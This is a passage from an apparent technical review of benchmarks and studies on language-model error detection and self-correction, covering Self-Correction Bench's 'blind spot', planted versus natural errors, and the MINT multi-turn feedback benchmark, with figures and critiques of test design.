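### What a correct answer adds

The physics solutions came from three 2026 models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and contained only errors the models had made themselves. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer through a false step. Eight models, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then checked the solutions for errors. Yeadon and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions a model objected to and the share of sound ones it accepted. A model that objected to every solution would score 50%.

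Giving the models the correct final answer raised their balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%. The share of wrong-answer solutions they caught rose by 30 percentage points. For solutions with a right answer but a false step, the share fell by 8 points, which could be chance with only 24 such solutions. So the models seem to have used the correct answer mainly to check the conclusion, and it didn't detectably help them check the reasoning.

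Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the models false information. When told that a solution's wrong answer was the known correct one, the models objected 66 points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. When a supposedly correct answer contradicted a sound solution, objections rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new objections the model blamed a correct step in the middle of the working. The models were apparently finding fault to explain the mismatch.

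A test that supplies the correct answer partly measures how well a model compares that answer with a solution's conclusion. To test whether the model can check an argument, a tester should leave the answer out or include solutions that reach the right answer through a false step.

### Self-Correction Bench: the same error in two places

A model might also treat an error differently depending on who seems to have made it. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing the same error either in the user's message, which the model then answers with a new reply, or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues. In the simplest cases, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3.

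Most of the models correct the user much more often than themselves. Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model ends with the right answer. Suppose a model gets 80% right when the error is in the user's message and 28.4% right when it is in the model's own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.284/0.80 = 0.645, or 64.5%. A blind spot of 0% means the model does equally well in both places, and 100% means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. Tsui sets the blind spot to zero if the model never succeeds with the error in the user's message, since it may not know how to solve the problem.

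The blind spot is a ratio, so a model with accuracies of 20% and 7.1% also has a blind spot of 64.5%, even though it rarely corrects the error in either place. Anyone reporting a blind spot should include both accuracies.

The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 GSM8K problems, each with a written solution in which GPT-4.1 planted one mistake. PRM800K-SC has 448 wrong solutions with natural errors, made by a language model other than the one being tested. Tsui tested 14 openly available models, none of them *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the replies and, on a sample of 238, agreed with two other models 95% of the time.

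| Dataset | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

These accuracies are averages over the 14 models. The average blind spot was 64.5%. When Tsui tested four of the models on logic puzzles and on problems about tracking shuffled objects, it was 62.8%.

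Models varied widely around this average. When the error was in the model's own reply, Llama-4-Scout answered 97.6% of the trivial questions correctly, while Qwen3-14B answered 0.4%. Qwen3-14B can surely add one and one, but it may just stop after "The answer is 3." because the reply already looks complete.

Few commercial services let testers write the beginning of the model's reply, so Tsui could test only two closed models, both from Anthropic and both since replaced. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 had the most trouble with the easiest questions. It corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply.

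### The models' own errors

Tsui also collected errors that small models had made themselves and failed to correct. The blind spot can't be calculated in the usual way for these errors, because selecting only uncorrected ones means the models' accuracy with the error in their own reply is zero. Instead, Tsui put each error into a user's message and counted how often the model that had made it reached the right answer. The models did so in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the source.

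This is far below the results for planted errors. When the user's message contained planted errors from GSM8K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 89.5%. Some of the difference arises because models make most of their own errors on problems that are hard for them. When Tsui left out two sets of very hard competition problems, the results for models' own mathematical errors from the largest source rose from 6–10% to 10–13%, still much lower than for planted errors.

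Tsui takes the 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum share of errors that the models knew enough to catch but didn't. But this range may not measure reflection, because the model starts a new reply and can take the same shortcut as in MathChat, solving the problem again. Showing that seeing the error helped would require comparing these results with repeated sampling on the same problems.

Tsui states that the 64.5% figure applies to the controlled experiment and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. It also doesn't show that models could fix two-thirds of their uncorrected mistakes if someone else pointed them out.

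### Training data and the word "Wait"

According to Tsui, a model corrects the user but not itself because its training data contained few examples of anyone correcting their own work. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm", in eight collections used for fine-tuning. In the ordinary collections, the median example contained none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models also write much more, which must account for part of the difference, and "but" does not always introduce a correction.

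The replies fit the explanation. On GSM8K-SC, the models used almost three times as many of these words when the error was in the user's message as when it was in their own reply.

Tsui then added "Wait" directly after the error in the model's reply, without training the model or telling it what was wrong. This reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, which would lower it from 64.5% to about 7%. "But" and "However" helped less. On GSM8K-SC, they raised accuracy from 18.3% to about 60%, while "Wait" raised it to 79.6%.

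The word "Wait" contains no mathematical information, so the models must already have been able to find the right answers. But Tsui adds it only after errors, so in this test it works as a warning. Adding it to every reply might fix some wrong answers and spoil some right ones. Because the benchmark includes no correct answers, these results can't show which would happen more often.

Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning that they did better when the error was in their own reply. Qwen3-32B can run with or without long reasoning, which lets us compare the two modes in the same model. Averaged over the three datasets, its accuracy with errors in its own reply was 4.5% without the reasoning, 79.3% with "Wait" added, and 89.4% with the reasoning.

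### Fine-tuning on correction examples

To test more directly whether training data explains the blind spot, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the collections written by reasoning models. This cut the blind spot by 76.0% on average.

| Dataset | Error in user's message: before | After | Error in model's reply: before | After | Blind spot: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
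| SCLI5 | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% | 82.9% | 8.8% |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% | 97.1% | 34.7% |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% | 88.9% | 21.2% |

Part of the reduction on SCLI5 and GSM8K-SC comes from the model getting worse at correcting errors in the user's message, which also lowers the measured blind spot. If that accuracy had stayed the same, the blind spot would have fallen to 22% instead of 8.8% on SCLI5, and to 44% instead of 34.7% on GSM8K-SC. Most of the reduction still reflects real improvement, since accuracy at correcting errors in the model's own reply rose by 48 points on SCLI5 and 34 points on GSM8K-SC.

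The model seems to have learned a habit of reconsidering what it has written. Getting better at mathematics is an unlikely cause, because more than 98% of the training examples were about other subjects, and a model that had improved that way should have done better with the user's errors too. Two models that DeepSeek had trained on about 600,000 such examples showed a somewhat larger reduction, 84.1% on average.

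### Is it the role or the position?

Moving an error from the user's message to the model's reply changes two things. The error now appears to be the model's own, and the model must interrupt its reply to correct it. When the error is in the user's message, the model responds in a new turn, where a correction is natural. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effects of these two changes.

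The same uncertainty affects his study of the models' activations, the internal numbers they compute as they process text. Tsui calculated the average difference in activations between the two placements and subtracted it while Llama-3.1-8B was processing an error in its own reply. On GSM8K-SC this raised accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. So this difference helps to prevent correction, but it could represent the apparent author of the error, its place in the conversation, or both. "Wait" hardly changed the activations in this direction, which suggests that it works in some other way.

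Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to separating the effect of role from that of position. They planted a wrong claim in a model's written reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other runs, they also repeated the claim word for word before the audit request, labeled as a user message, calculator output or an entry in the system's memory. The best of these labels raised the share of replies that explicitly rejected the claim by 17 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and type of problem. The increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 cases.

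Repeating the claim could itself have drawn the model's attention to it. To test this, the researchers also repeated it in the same position but still presented it as the model's own reasoning. For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics problems, this raised the rate of explicit rejection by only 6.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Labelling the repeated claim as a memory added another 46.7 points. So position alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. But each setting had only 30 problems, and the researchers had picked ones on which the model had already failed to correct itself.

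They also measured success differently from Tsui, counting a model as successful only if it said that the claim was wrong. Models often ignored the claim and worked out the right answer without commenting on it. When they scored final answers instead, the labels made no significant difference. Their result therefore supports the idea that models are more willing to criticise a claim that seems to come from elsewhere, but not that this helps them solve more problems.

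### Planted errors and own errors

A model can catch a planted error more easily than one of its own, even when the two look exactly the same. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) studied small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. They planted errors in a fifth of the training solutions and followed each error with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

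The researchers tried to make the planted errors realistic. For multiplication, they collected natural errors from models trained on correct solutions only, and their error-planting program could reproduce at least 95% of these exactly. They then gave the trained models solutions that stopped just after an error, some with planted errors and some with natural ones.

On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma-3 recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, recognising 100% of the planted errors and 78% of the natural ones, but its rate of correct repairs fell from 99% on planted errors to 40% on natural ones, and it sometimes identified a mistake and then repeated it.

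Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to catch an error depends on the context in which the error occurs. A program can plant a wrong carry in any sum, including easy ones where the model can detect the wrong digit. The model makes its own carrying errors in sums it finds difficult, and the same difficulty may keep it from detecting them afterwards. These were very small models that had trained on planted errors, so the gap between catching planted errors and catching their own may be narrower in other models. Still, a high score on planted errors is weak evidence that a model will catch its own.

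### Choosing a test

Planted errors are the better choice for comparing several models. Using problems that all the models reliably solve on the first pass makes it likely that a failure comes from the planted error and not from the mathematics. The errors should also come from a source unrelated to the models under test. If GPT-4 writes the wrong solutions, models related to it may follow them unusually easily, which could help or hurt their results.

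A tester who wants to know how a particular model behaves in use needs that model's own errors. The simplest way to get them is to sample several answers to each problem and keep the wrong ones. For each wrong answer, the model should then attempt the problem again twice, once with the wrong answer in view and once with only the problem. If it succeeds 35% of the time after seeing its error and 30% of the time from a fresh start, the error and any feedback on it added only 5 percentage points.

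A test should warn the model that a solution is wrong only if users will be able to do the same. A programmer whose code crashes can tell the model that the code is wrong. A student who asks a tutor to look over their homework usually can't give such a warning, so the tutor's test should omit it and mix correct and wrong solutions in a realistic proportion. If a tutor objects to 80% of wrong solutions and 20% of correct ones, and 10 out of 100 solutions are wrong, it will object to 8 wrong solutions and 18 correct ones, so most of its objections will be mistaken.

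Running the same errors with and without a warning shows whether a model has trouble noticing errors or correcting them. A model that reaches the right answer 75% of the time with a warning and 30% without can usually produce a correct solution but often doesn't notice that it needs to. The errors have to be in the same place in the conversation in both runs. A model used as a tutor will mostly encounter errors in the user's messages, while a model working alone on a long task will encounter them in its own earlier output. Test results for one kind of error are a poor guide to the other.

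## Measuring improvement over several turns with the MINT benchmark

Some tests let a model make its own mistakes and then measure how much it improves with more turns and better advice. The best known is MINT, which Wang and colleagues built from 586 problems in eight existing datasets.

| Type of problem | Datasets | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | MATH (100), MMLU (76), TheoremQA (49), GSM8K (48), HotpotQA (43) | 316 |
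| Programming | MBPP (91), HumanEval (45) | 136 |
| Household tasks | ALFWorld (134) | 134 |

MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, TheoremQA contains questions that require a theorem, and HotpotQA contains questions whose answers combine facts from several articles. ALFWorld is a text simulation of a house. In one task, the model has to find a lettuce, clean it and put it on the dining table.

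### How one problem runs

On each turn, the model either writes Python code or proposes a solution. If it writes code, MINT runs the code and returns the output. In reasoning problems, the code can search Wikipedia, and in household tasks, it can open cupboards and move objects.

The model may propose at most two solutions. If the first is wrong, a simulated user says so. The problem ends when the model proposes a correct solution, uses up its two proposals or reaches the interaction limit k. The model receives messages with the number of turns and proposals it has left. Wang and colleagues tested each value of k from 1 to 5.

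Each time a model runs code, it uses one of its k turns. A model with five turns might run code four times and then answer once, leaving no earlier answer to reflect on. It might also answer in each of its first two turns. A higher success rate at k = 5 than at k = 1 can therefore come from the tools, the second attempt or reflection.

In a second set of runs, all with k = 5, GPT-4 simulates a more helpful user. It gives written feedback after every turn, even when the model has only run code.

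### What the feedback-giver knows

By default, GPT-4 isn't given the correct answer. The feedback-giver's instructions, in the appendix, have a space for the correct solution, which contains "NOT GIVEN" in the standard runs. But GPT-4 does receive the whole conversation, including any message saying that the model's answer is wrong, which is called oracle feedback. So GPT-4 has to rely on its own judgement until the model proposes a solution, and after a wrong proposal it has confirmation that there is a mistake.

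An example from the appendix shows the difference. The problem asks for the product of the three roots of x³ − 3x − 5 = 0, which is 5. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly states that the product is minus the constant term, but it enters the constant as 5 instead of −5 and gets −5. GPT-4 approves the work and suggests submitting it. After the answer is marked wrong, GPT-4 attributes the error to the formula and supplies another, which is the same formula for a cubic, but this time it writes the constant correctly as −5. GPT-3.5-turbo copies the new numbers and gets 5.

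MINT counts this as a success with language feedback, although the diagnosis was wrong and the comment left the model with almost nothing to work out. Even when GPT-4 has not seen the answer, it can solve the problem itself and give the answer away.

Wang and colleagues also varied the feedback to GPT-3.5-turbo, which solved 35.9% of the problems without comments. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of feedback from GPT-4 added.

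| Feedback from GPT-4 | Reasoning | Household | Programming | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments after every turn (standard) | +13.4 | +24.6 | +9.6 | +15.1 |
| The same, but GPT-4 sees the correct solution | +16.9 | −9.0 | +18.4 | +11.4 |
| Only "good" or "bad" after every turn | +2.2 | +6.0 | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| Comments only on proposed solutions | +5.3 | +4.5 | +0.7 | +4.1 |

GPT-4's comments on reasoning and programming tasks were more useful when it was given the correct solution, so the standard setting, which withholds the solution, is harder for the tested model. On household tasks, giving GPT-4 the solution made its comments less useful. A task such as putting a clean lettuce on a table can be done in many ways, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4 became confused when the tested model's actions differed from those in the solution.

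The last row matters most for reflection. When GPT-4 commented only on proposed solutions, almost three-quarters of the gain disappeared. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from advice that helped the model reach a first answer, rather than correct one. But GPT-4 also made fewer comments in this setting, so it is hard to tell whether their timing or their number caused the drop.

### Three measures

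The *success rate* SR_k is the percentage of problems the model solves when it may use up to k turns. Wang and colleagues start every problem afresh for each k, so SR₅ and SR₄ come from different sets of conversations, and the success rate can fall as k grows. Google's chat-bison went from 15.9% at k = 2 to 13.0% at k = 4. This fall does not mean that the model replaced correct answers with wrong ones. MINT cannot detect such losses because it ends each problem as soon as the model gets it right.

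The *slope* b estimates how many percentage points each extra turn adds. It comes from fitting the straight line a + bk to the five success rates, with a and b chosen to make the sum of the squared errors, Σ(a + bk − SR_k)², as small as possible. For k from 1 to 5, the solution is

b = (2·SR₅ + SR₄ − SR₂ − 2·SR₁) / 10

The middle value, SR₃, drops out, and the first and last count double.

The *feedback gain* is the success rate at k = 5 with GPT-4's comments minus the success rate at k = 5 without them:

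Δ_feedback = SR₅(with comments) − SR₅(without)

Both runs allow the same number of turns and proposals, and in both the model is told when its answer is wrong. The difference between them therefore comes from the comments or from chance.

Two of Anthropic's models from 2023, Claude 2 and the lighter Claude Instant, show how the slope works.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | Slope |
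|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant | 12.1% | 32.2% | 39.2% | 44.4% | 45.9% | +8.0 |
| Claude 2 | 26.4% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 39.8% | 39.9% | +3.1 |

For Claude Instant, b = (91.8 + 44.4 − 32.2 − 24.2) / 10 = 7.98. For Claude 2, b = (79.8 + 39.8 − 35.5 − 52.8) / 10 = 3.13. Claude 2 leads by 14 points at k = 1 and by 3 at k = 2, but Claude Instant leads by 3 points at k = 3 and by 6 at k = 5.

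### Why Claude Instant overtakes Claude 2

Wang and colleagues conclude that a better single-turn score doesn't guarantee a better multi-turn score, and that Claude Instant is better than Claude 2 at improving through interaction. But Claude 2 has the lower overall score at k = 5 because it completes only 14.2% of the household tasks, while Claude Instant completes 47.0%. Claude 2 is still slightly ahead on reasoning (52.2% against 50.0%) and programming (36.8% against 35.3%), so these results give no reason to prefer Claude Instant as a mathematics tutor.

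Claude 2 also used few of its five available turns, averaging 1.9 on reasoning problems, compared with 2.8 for Claude Instant and 4.2 for GPT-3.5-turbo. A model that proposes a solution on each of its first two turns is finished after the second, so raising k to 5 can't help it. A flat slope may therefore mean that a model answers quickly, so testers should report the average number of turns used alongside the slope.

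The slope depends heavily on the score at k = 1, where scores usually depart from a straight line. Claude Instant gained 20 points from its second turn but less than 2 from its fifth. Fitting the line only to k = 2 through 5 lowers Claude Instant's slope from 8.0 to 4.6 and Claude 2's from 3.1 to 1.7. Claude Instant still has the steeper slope, but the gap shrinks from almost 5 points a turn to about 3.

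A model that scores low at k = 1 may still be able to solve the problems in one turn. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024) tested several models on MINT's 316 reasoning problems with a simpler prompt and no tools. GPT-3.5-turbo got 46.7% right on its first answer, compared with 3.2% at k = 1 under MINT's own procedure. Llama-3.1-70B got 64.8%, compared with 37.0%. The paper suggests that MINT's long instructions about tools and output formats may explain the gap. The researchers also used GPT-4o to mark the answers, which could account for a little of it.

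They report that under MINT's procedure, GPT-3.5-turbo reached 53.5% at k = 5, a rise of 50 points from k = 1. Had it started at 46.7%, the rise would have been 7 points. Much of the apparent improvement over several turns may be the model recovering from a bad start. For example, MINT requires models to mark code and solutions with particular tags, and replies to an unmarked message with an explanation of the format. A model that omits the tags fails at k = 1 but can try again at k = 2 using the explanation.

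### Choosing problems with one of the tested models

To select problems that need several turns, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-turbo on their initial collection and removed the problems it finished within two turns (fewer than two, according to the appendix). They then tested the same model on the remaining problems. Its slope of 8.2 is the steepest of the 20 models for which they report one.

The selection probably inflated that slope. Suppose a model solves 400 of 1,000 problems on the first turn and 600 within five turns, a gain of 20 points. If the testers remove those 400, the model solves none of the remaining 600 on the first turn and 200 within five turns, a gain of 33 points. Another model with the same overall scores, but whose successes are independent of the first model's, would still gain 20 points on the reduced set.

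Real models tend to do well on the same problems, so the selection will have steepened the other slopes too, by an amount that depends on how closely each model resembles GPT-3.5-turbo. Under the simpler prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo could answer almost half of the reasoning problems in one turn, which casts doubt on whether the problems need several. It would be fairer to choose the problems using a model that is not in the comparison.

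### Gains from language feedback

Gains from feedback among the open models ranged from 1.7 to 17.2 points. The table includes the models at both extremes. GPT-4 wrote all the feedback, including the feedback on its own solutions.

| Model | SR₅ without comments | With comments | Gain | Reasoning | Household | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA-7B, instruction-tuned | 8.7% | 25.9% | +17.2 | +9.2 | +45.5 | +8.1 |
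| CodeLLaMA-34B, base | 28.2% | 42.7% | +14.5 | +13.0 | +20.9 | +11.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 21.7% | +9.0 | −0.3 | +35.8 | +4.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 7.3% | 9.0% | +1.7 | +1.0 | +2.2 | +2.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36.2% | 51.4% | +15.2 | +13.6 | +24.6 | +9.6 |
| Claude 2 | 39.9% | 50.0% | +10.1 | +2.8 | +26.9 | +10.3 |
| Claude Instant | 45.9% | 52.4% | +6.5 | +4.4 | +6.0 | +11.8 |
| GPT-4 | 69.5% | 68.8% | −0.7 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −2.9 |

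Household tasks make up less than a quarter of the problems but often account for most of the total. They contribute about 8 of Vicuna-7B's 9 points and 6 of Claude 2's 10. A comment such as "look in the fridge" can turn a failed household task into a success. Following such a comment is a useful skill, but it has little in common with finding a mistake in a derivation. The reasoning column is the relevant one for claims about mathematical reflection, though it also includes questions about facts.

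GPT-4's score fell by 0.7 points when it received its own comments, a difference of about four problems that could easily be chance. On MINT's project page, Wang and colleagues write that models "hardly benefit from self-feedback", but GPT-4 is the only model they tested exactly this way. The result fits the idea that the other models improved because GPT-4's feedback contained information they lacked. If so, the feedback gain measures how much of that information a model can use, and a strong model will show a small gain because less of the information is new to it.

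The gain also depends on which model gives the feedback. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the solver, comments from GPT-4 raised the success rate by 15.2 points, and comments from Claude Instant raised it by only 1.5. Comments from another version of GPT-3.5-turbo, a slightly better solver, lowered it by 10.4 points, and those from LLaMA-2-70B-chat lowered it by 14.0. Comments from the instruction-tuned CodeLLaMA-34B raised it by 3.2 points, although that model was the weakest solver of the seven. Wang and colleagues suggest that solving problems and giving feedback may be unrelated skills. The small gains may be due to chance, so they are weak evidence, but the large losses show that bad feedback can be worse than none. Gains from feedback can therefore be compared only when the same model wrote the comments.

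### Models with further training

Companies usually train a base model further before releasing it. In *instruction tuning*, they use supervised fine-tuning to train it on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train it with scores based on people's preferences between answers. Wang and colleagues found that both kinds of training generally lowered success at k = 5, with or without GPT-4's comments. Instruction tuning lowered CodeLLaMA-34B's success rate by 11.1 points without comments and 15.4 with them. Human-feedback training lowered LLaMA-2-70B's by 8.5 points without comments and 8.7 with them.

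The table gives success rates at k = 5 without comments. The chat versions of LLaMA-2 had human-feedback training.

| Model | Reasoning | Household | Programming | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, base | 3.5% | 50.0% | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 19.6% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 11.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, base | 18.7% | 59.0% | 12.5% | 26.4% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 20.2% | 21.6% | 8.8% | 17.9% |
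| CodeLLaMA-34B, base | 17.4% | 63.4% | 18.4% | 28.2% |
| CodeLLaMA-34B, instruction-tuned | 14.9% | 37.3% | 2.2% | 17.1% |
| Lemur-70B, base | 16.1% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Lemur-70B, instruction-tuned | 31.6% | 59.7% | 27.2% | 37.0% |

The LLaMA-2 chat models did worse overall than the base models. They did much worse on household tasks, but better on reasoning at every size. The results are therefore poor evidence that human-feedback training harms a model's ability to reconsider a mathematical answer. The researchers are cautious about the cause and leave it to later work.

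CodeLLaMA's performance drops sharply on programming, largely because of formatting. The instruction-tuned 34B model wrapped its code in a tag that its developers had used to make training data, instead of the tag MINT requires. It did this on every programming problem but no others. In an example from the appendix, it switched to the required tag only after two error messages.

Lemur-70B, CodeLLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B were exceptions to the general decline and improved with instruction tuning. Vicuna-7B is a version of LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations. Wang and colleagues suspect that multi-turn conversations in the training data explain the improvement in Vicuna-7B and Lemur. They also describe Lemur as an exception in its use of feedback, but its gain from feedback fell slightly, from 7.5 to 6.7 points. Its success rate with feedback rose from 33.8% to 43.7% because its success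 rate without feedback was higher after tuning.

Vicuna-13B had the same kind of training as Vicuna-7B and did worse than its base model. On about 90% of the programming problems, it put a backslash before underscores, which makes Python reject the code. The same error appeared in 15% of the ShareGPT conversations. In one example, GPT-4 pointed out the backslashes, and Vicuna-13B apologised, said it would remove them, and wrote them again in its next three pieces of code.

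### Comparing simulated and human feedback

To test whether GPT-4's comments are a fair substitute for a person's, Wang and colleagues took 113 conversations, cut each off at a random turn, and had two people write the next comment. Two other people then compared these comments with GPT-4's and judged GPT-4's more helpful in 54.9% of cases, equally helpful in 36.3%, and less helpful in 8.8%.

A rating of helpfulness reflects how a comment reads, and a fluent comment can mislead, so the researchers also had GPT-3.5-turbo continue after each kind of comment. Out of 113 problems, it succeeded on 37 (32.7%) after a human comment and 38 (33.6%) after one from GPT-4. This is better evidence than the ratings that the two kinds of comment are interchangeable, though a sample this small could miss a difference of several percentage points.

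The human writers wrote their comments for the study, spending an average of 96 seconds on each. Actual users may be less patient or know less about the subject. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may not cover all the ways people respond. But testing a model with GPT-4's comments cost only about $100, roughly 7% of what they estimate human annotators would cost.

### The text-only version

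Many models trained for mathematics write their reasoning in words and can't use Python. To test such models, Zhang and colleagues adapted part of MINT. They kept 273 problems: 100 from MATH, 76 from MMLU, 49 from TheoremQA and 48 from GSM8K.

| | MINT | Text-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 586 of three types | 273, described as mathematics |
| Tools | Python | None |
| Solutions the model may propose | 2 | 5 |
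| Language feedback | One run with, one without | Always present |
| Gain | SR₅ with comments − SR₅ without | Accuracy at k = 5 − accuracy at k = 1 |

Without tools, the model proposes a solution in every turn. The result at k = 1 therefore measures only first attempts, and all later success comes from another attempt after a wrong answer. In this respect, the version without tools tests the correction of mistakes more cleanly than the original does. After each wrong answer, the model is told that it was wrong and receives a comment from GPT-4.

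The gain, however, has a different meaning. Let A₁ be accuracy on the first turn and A₅ accuracy after up to five turns with comments. Let N₅ be the accuracy the model would reach after five turns if it heard only that its answers were wrong. Then

A₅ − A₁ = (A₅ − N₅) + (N₅ − A₁)

The first bracket is the benefit of the comments, which MINT's feedback gain measures, and the second is the benefit of trying again. Zhang and colleagues report no run without comments, so N₅ is unknown and their gain combines the two benefits. If a model rises from 25% to 40% but would have reached 36% by trying again without comments, the comments account for 4 of the 15 points. The gain from trying again may not come from reflection either, and repeated sampling could help to check this.

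The multiple-choice questions make this worse. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that tried a new option after each rejection would get every question right by its fourth attempt. If it guessed blindly, it would get about 19 of the 76 questions right on its first attempt and the other 57 later. Its score over the whole set would rise by 21 points, more than the 17.2 points Zhang and colleagues report for a reflectively trained model. The original MINT limits the problem by allowing only two proposals, but blind guessing would still succeed on half of these questions. Wang and colleagues say that a better measure would penalise repeated guessing.

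Some of the 273 problems are probably not mathematics either. The MMLU subjects that Wang and colleagues selected include virology, astronomy and world religions, and the text-only version keeps all 76 MMLU questions. A tester using this version should drop those questions and add a run in which the only feedback is that the model's answer is wrong.

### Later results

Nobody appears to have published MINT scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. The most recent results are from 2024, when *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* tested six models on the 316 reasoning problems, with up to three attempts at each. GPT-4o commented on each wrong answer and was given the correct one, unlike GPT-4 in MINT's standard runs. The last column was calculated for this report.

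| Model | First answer | After up to three | Gain | Share of wrong first answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 85.8% | 10.5 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.8% | 79.4% | 14.6 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7% | 73.3% | 19.6 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 46.7% | 71.7% | 25.0 | 47% |
| Qwen-Math | 21.5% | 34.2% | 12.7 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 15.5% | 50.9% | 35.4 | 42% |

DeepSeek-Math's gain from feedback is more than three times GPT-4o's, but the two models repaired almost exactly the same share of the problems they had left. DeepSeek-Math had more left to repair, 84.5% of the problems compared with GPT-4o's 24.7%. Five of the six models repaired between 41% and 47% of their remaining problems, so the differences in gain among those five come almost entirely from where they started. Only Qwen-Math falls outside this range, which is not apparent from its gain of 12.7 points.

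The five models may not be equally good at reflection, even though their shares are similar. The problems GPT-4o fails are presumably harder than those DeepSeek-Math fails, and all the models had help from the same well-informed source. People who checked a sample of GPT-4o's comments on other problems accepted 85.8% of them. The faults included criticisms of steps that the model had got right.

Other teams have used parts of MINT as a general test of ability. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports only success at turn 5 on the programming and mathematics problems. OpenMath-Mistral-7B, a specialised model, solved 5.3% of the mathematics problems, compared with 26.2% for the general-purpose Mistral-7B-Instruct. On the ordinary MATH test, OpenMath-Mistral-7B scored 39.1% and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 9.5%. This resembles the pattern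 in MathChat, but the cause is unclear because the paper gives no results for earlier turns and no count of format errors. *AIOS* (2024), a study of software for running AI agents, used only the programming problems, with k = 5.

In 2026, papers such as *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of how well models follow changing instructions, mention MINT as earlier work but use their own tasks. MINT may have become too easy. GPT-4 solved 69.5% of its problems in 2023, and current models would probably get most of them right on the first turn. That would leave few wrong answers to repair, so a new version would need harder problems.

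It could also control for how much the model writes, since a higher k in MINT gives a model more room to reason as well as more feedback. *MT-PingEval* (2026) keeps the total amount of text fixed while changing the number of turns. In its games, each player has information the other lacks, and the models generally failed to improve with more turns and often got worse.

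## Checking whether the model uses what the feedback says

A model that changes its answer to the shoe problem from $180 to $360 after a comment may have used what the comment said, or it may have changed its answer only because the comment indicated that $180 was wrong. A tester can find out which by running the second turn several times with the same question and wrong answer but different feedback.

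| Feedback | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "$60 buys one pair, not both of a child's pairs." | c |
| Empty | "That is wrong. Try again." | e |
| Misleading | "The price is right, but you should have multiplied it by two." | m |

The difference c − e is the benefit of what the comment says, and e − m is the harm a false comment does. A model that ignores the content will score about the same in all three runs. A model that follows any comment will show large differences for both, while one that checks comments against the problem will have a large c − e and a small e − m. MINT's feedback gain is a version of c − e, measured over five turns.

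*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) shows how much models can improve by retrying a problem without any comments on their work. Thirteen openly available models had up to ten attempts at each problem, stopping at the first correct answer. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, retrying without comments raised average accuracy by 20.7 points. The gain was 24.7 points with comments the models wrote for themselves, and 36.9 with comments from the best teacher model for each solver. More than half of the largest gain was therefore available without comments. Picking the best teacher after seeing the results also slightly inflates the 36.9 figure.

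The content of feedback matters more in some tasks than in others. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated English requirements into a formal logic of time, and their accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 points higher when they received specific corrections than when they were only told to try again. But in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-mini did best on a set of puzzles when the researchers prompted it again from where it had stopped, and did worse with more detailed feedback.

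### Feedback written with the answer in view

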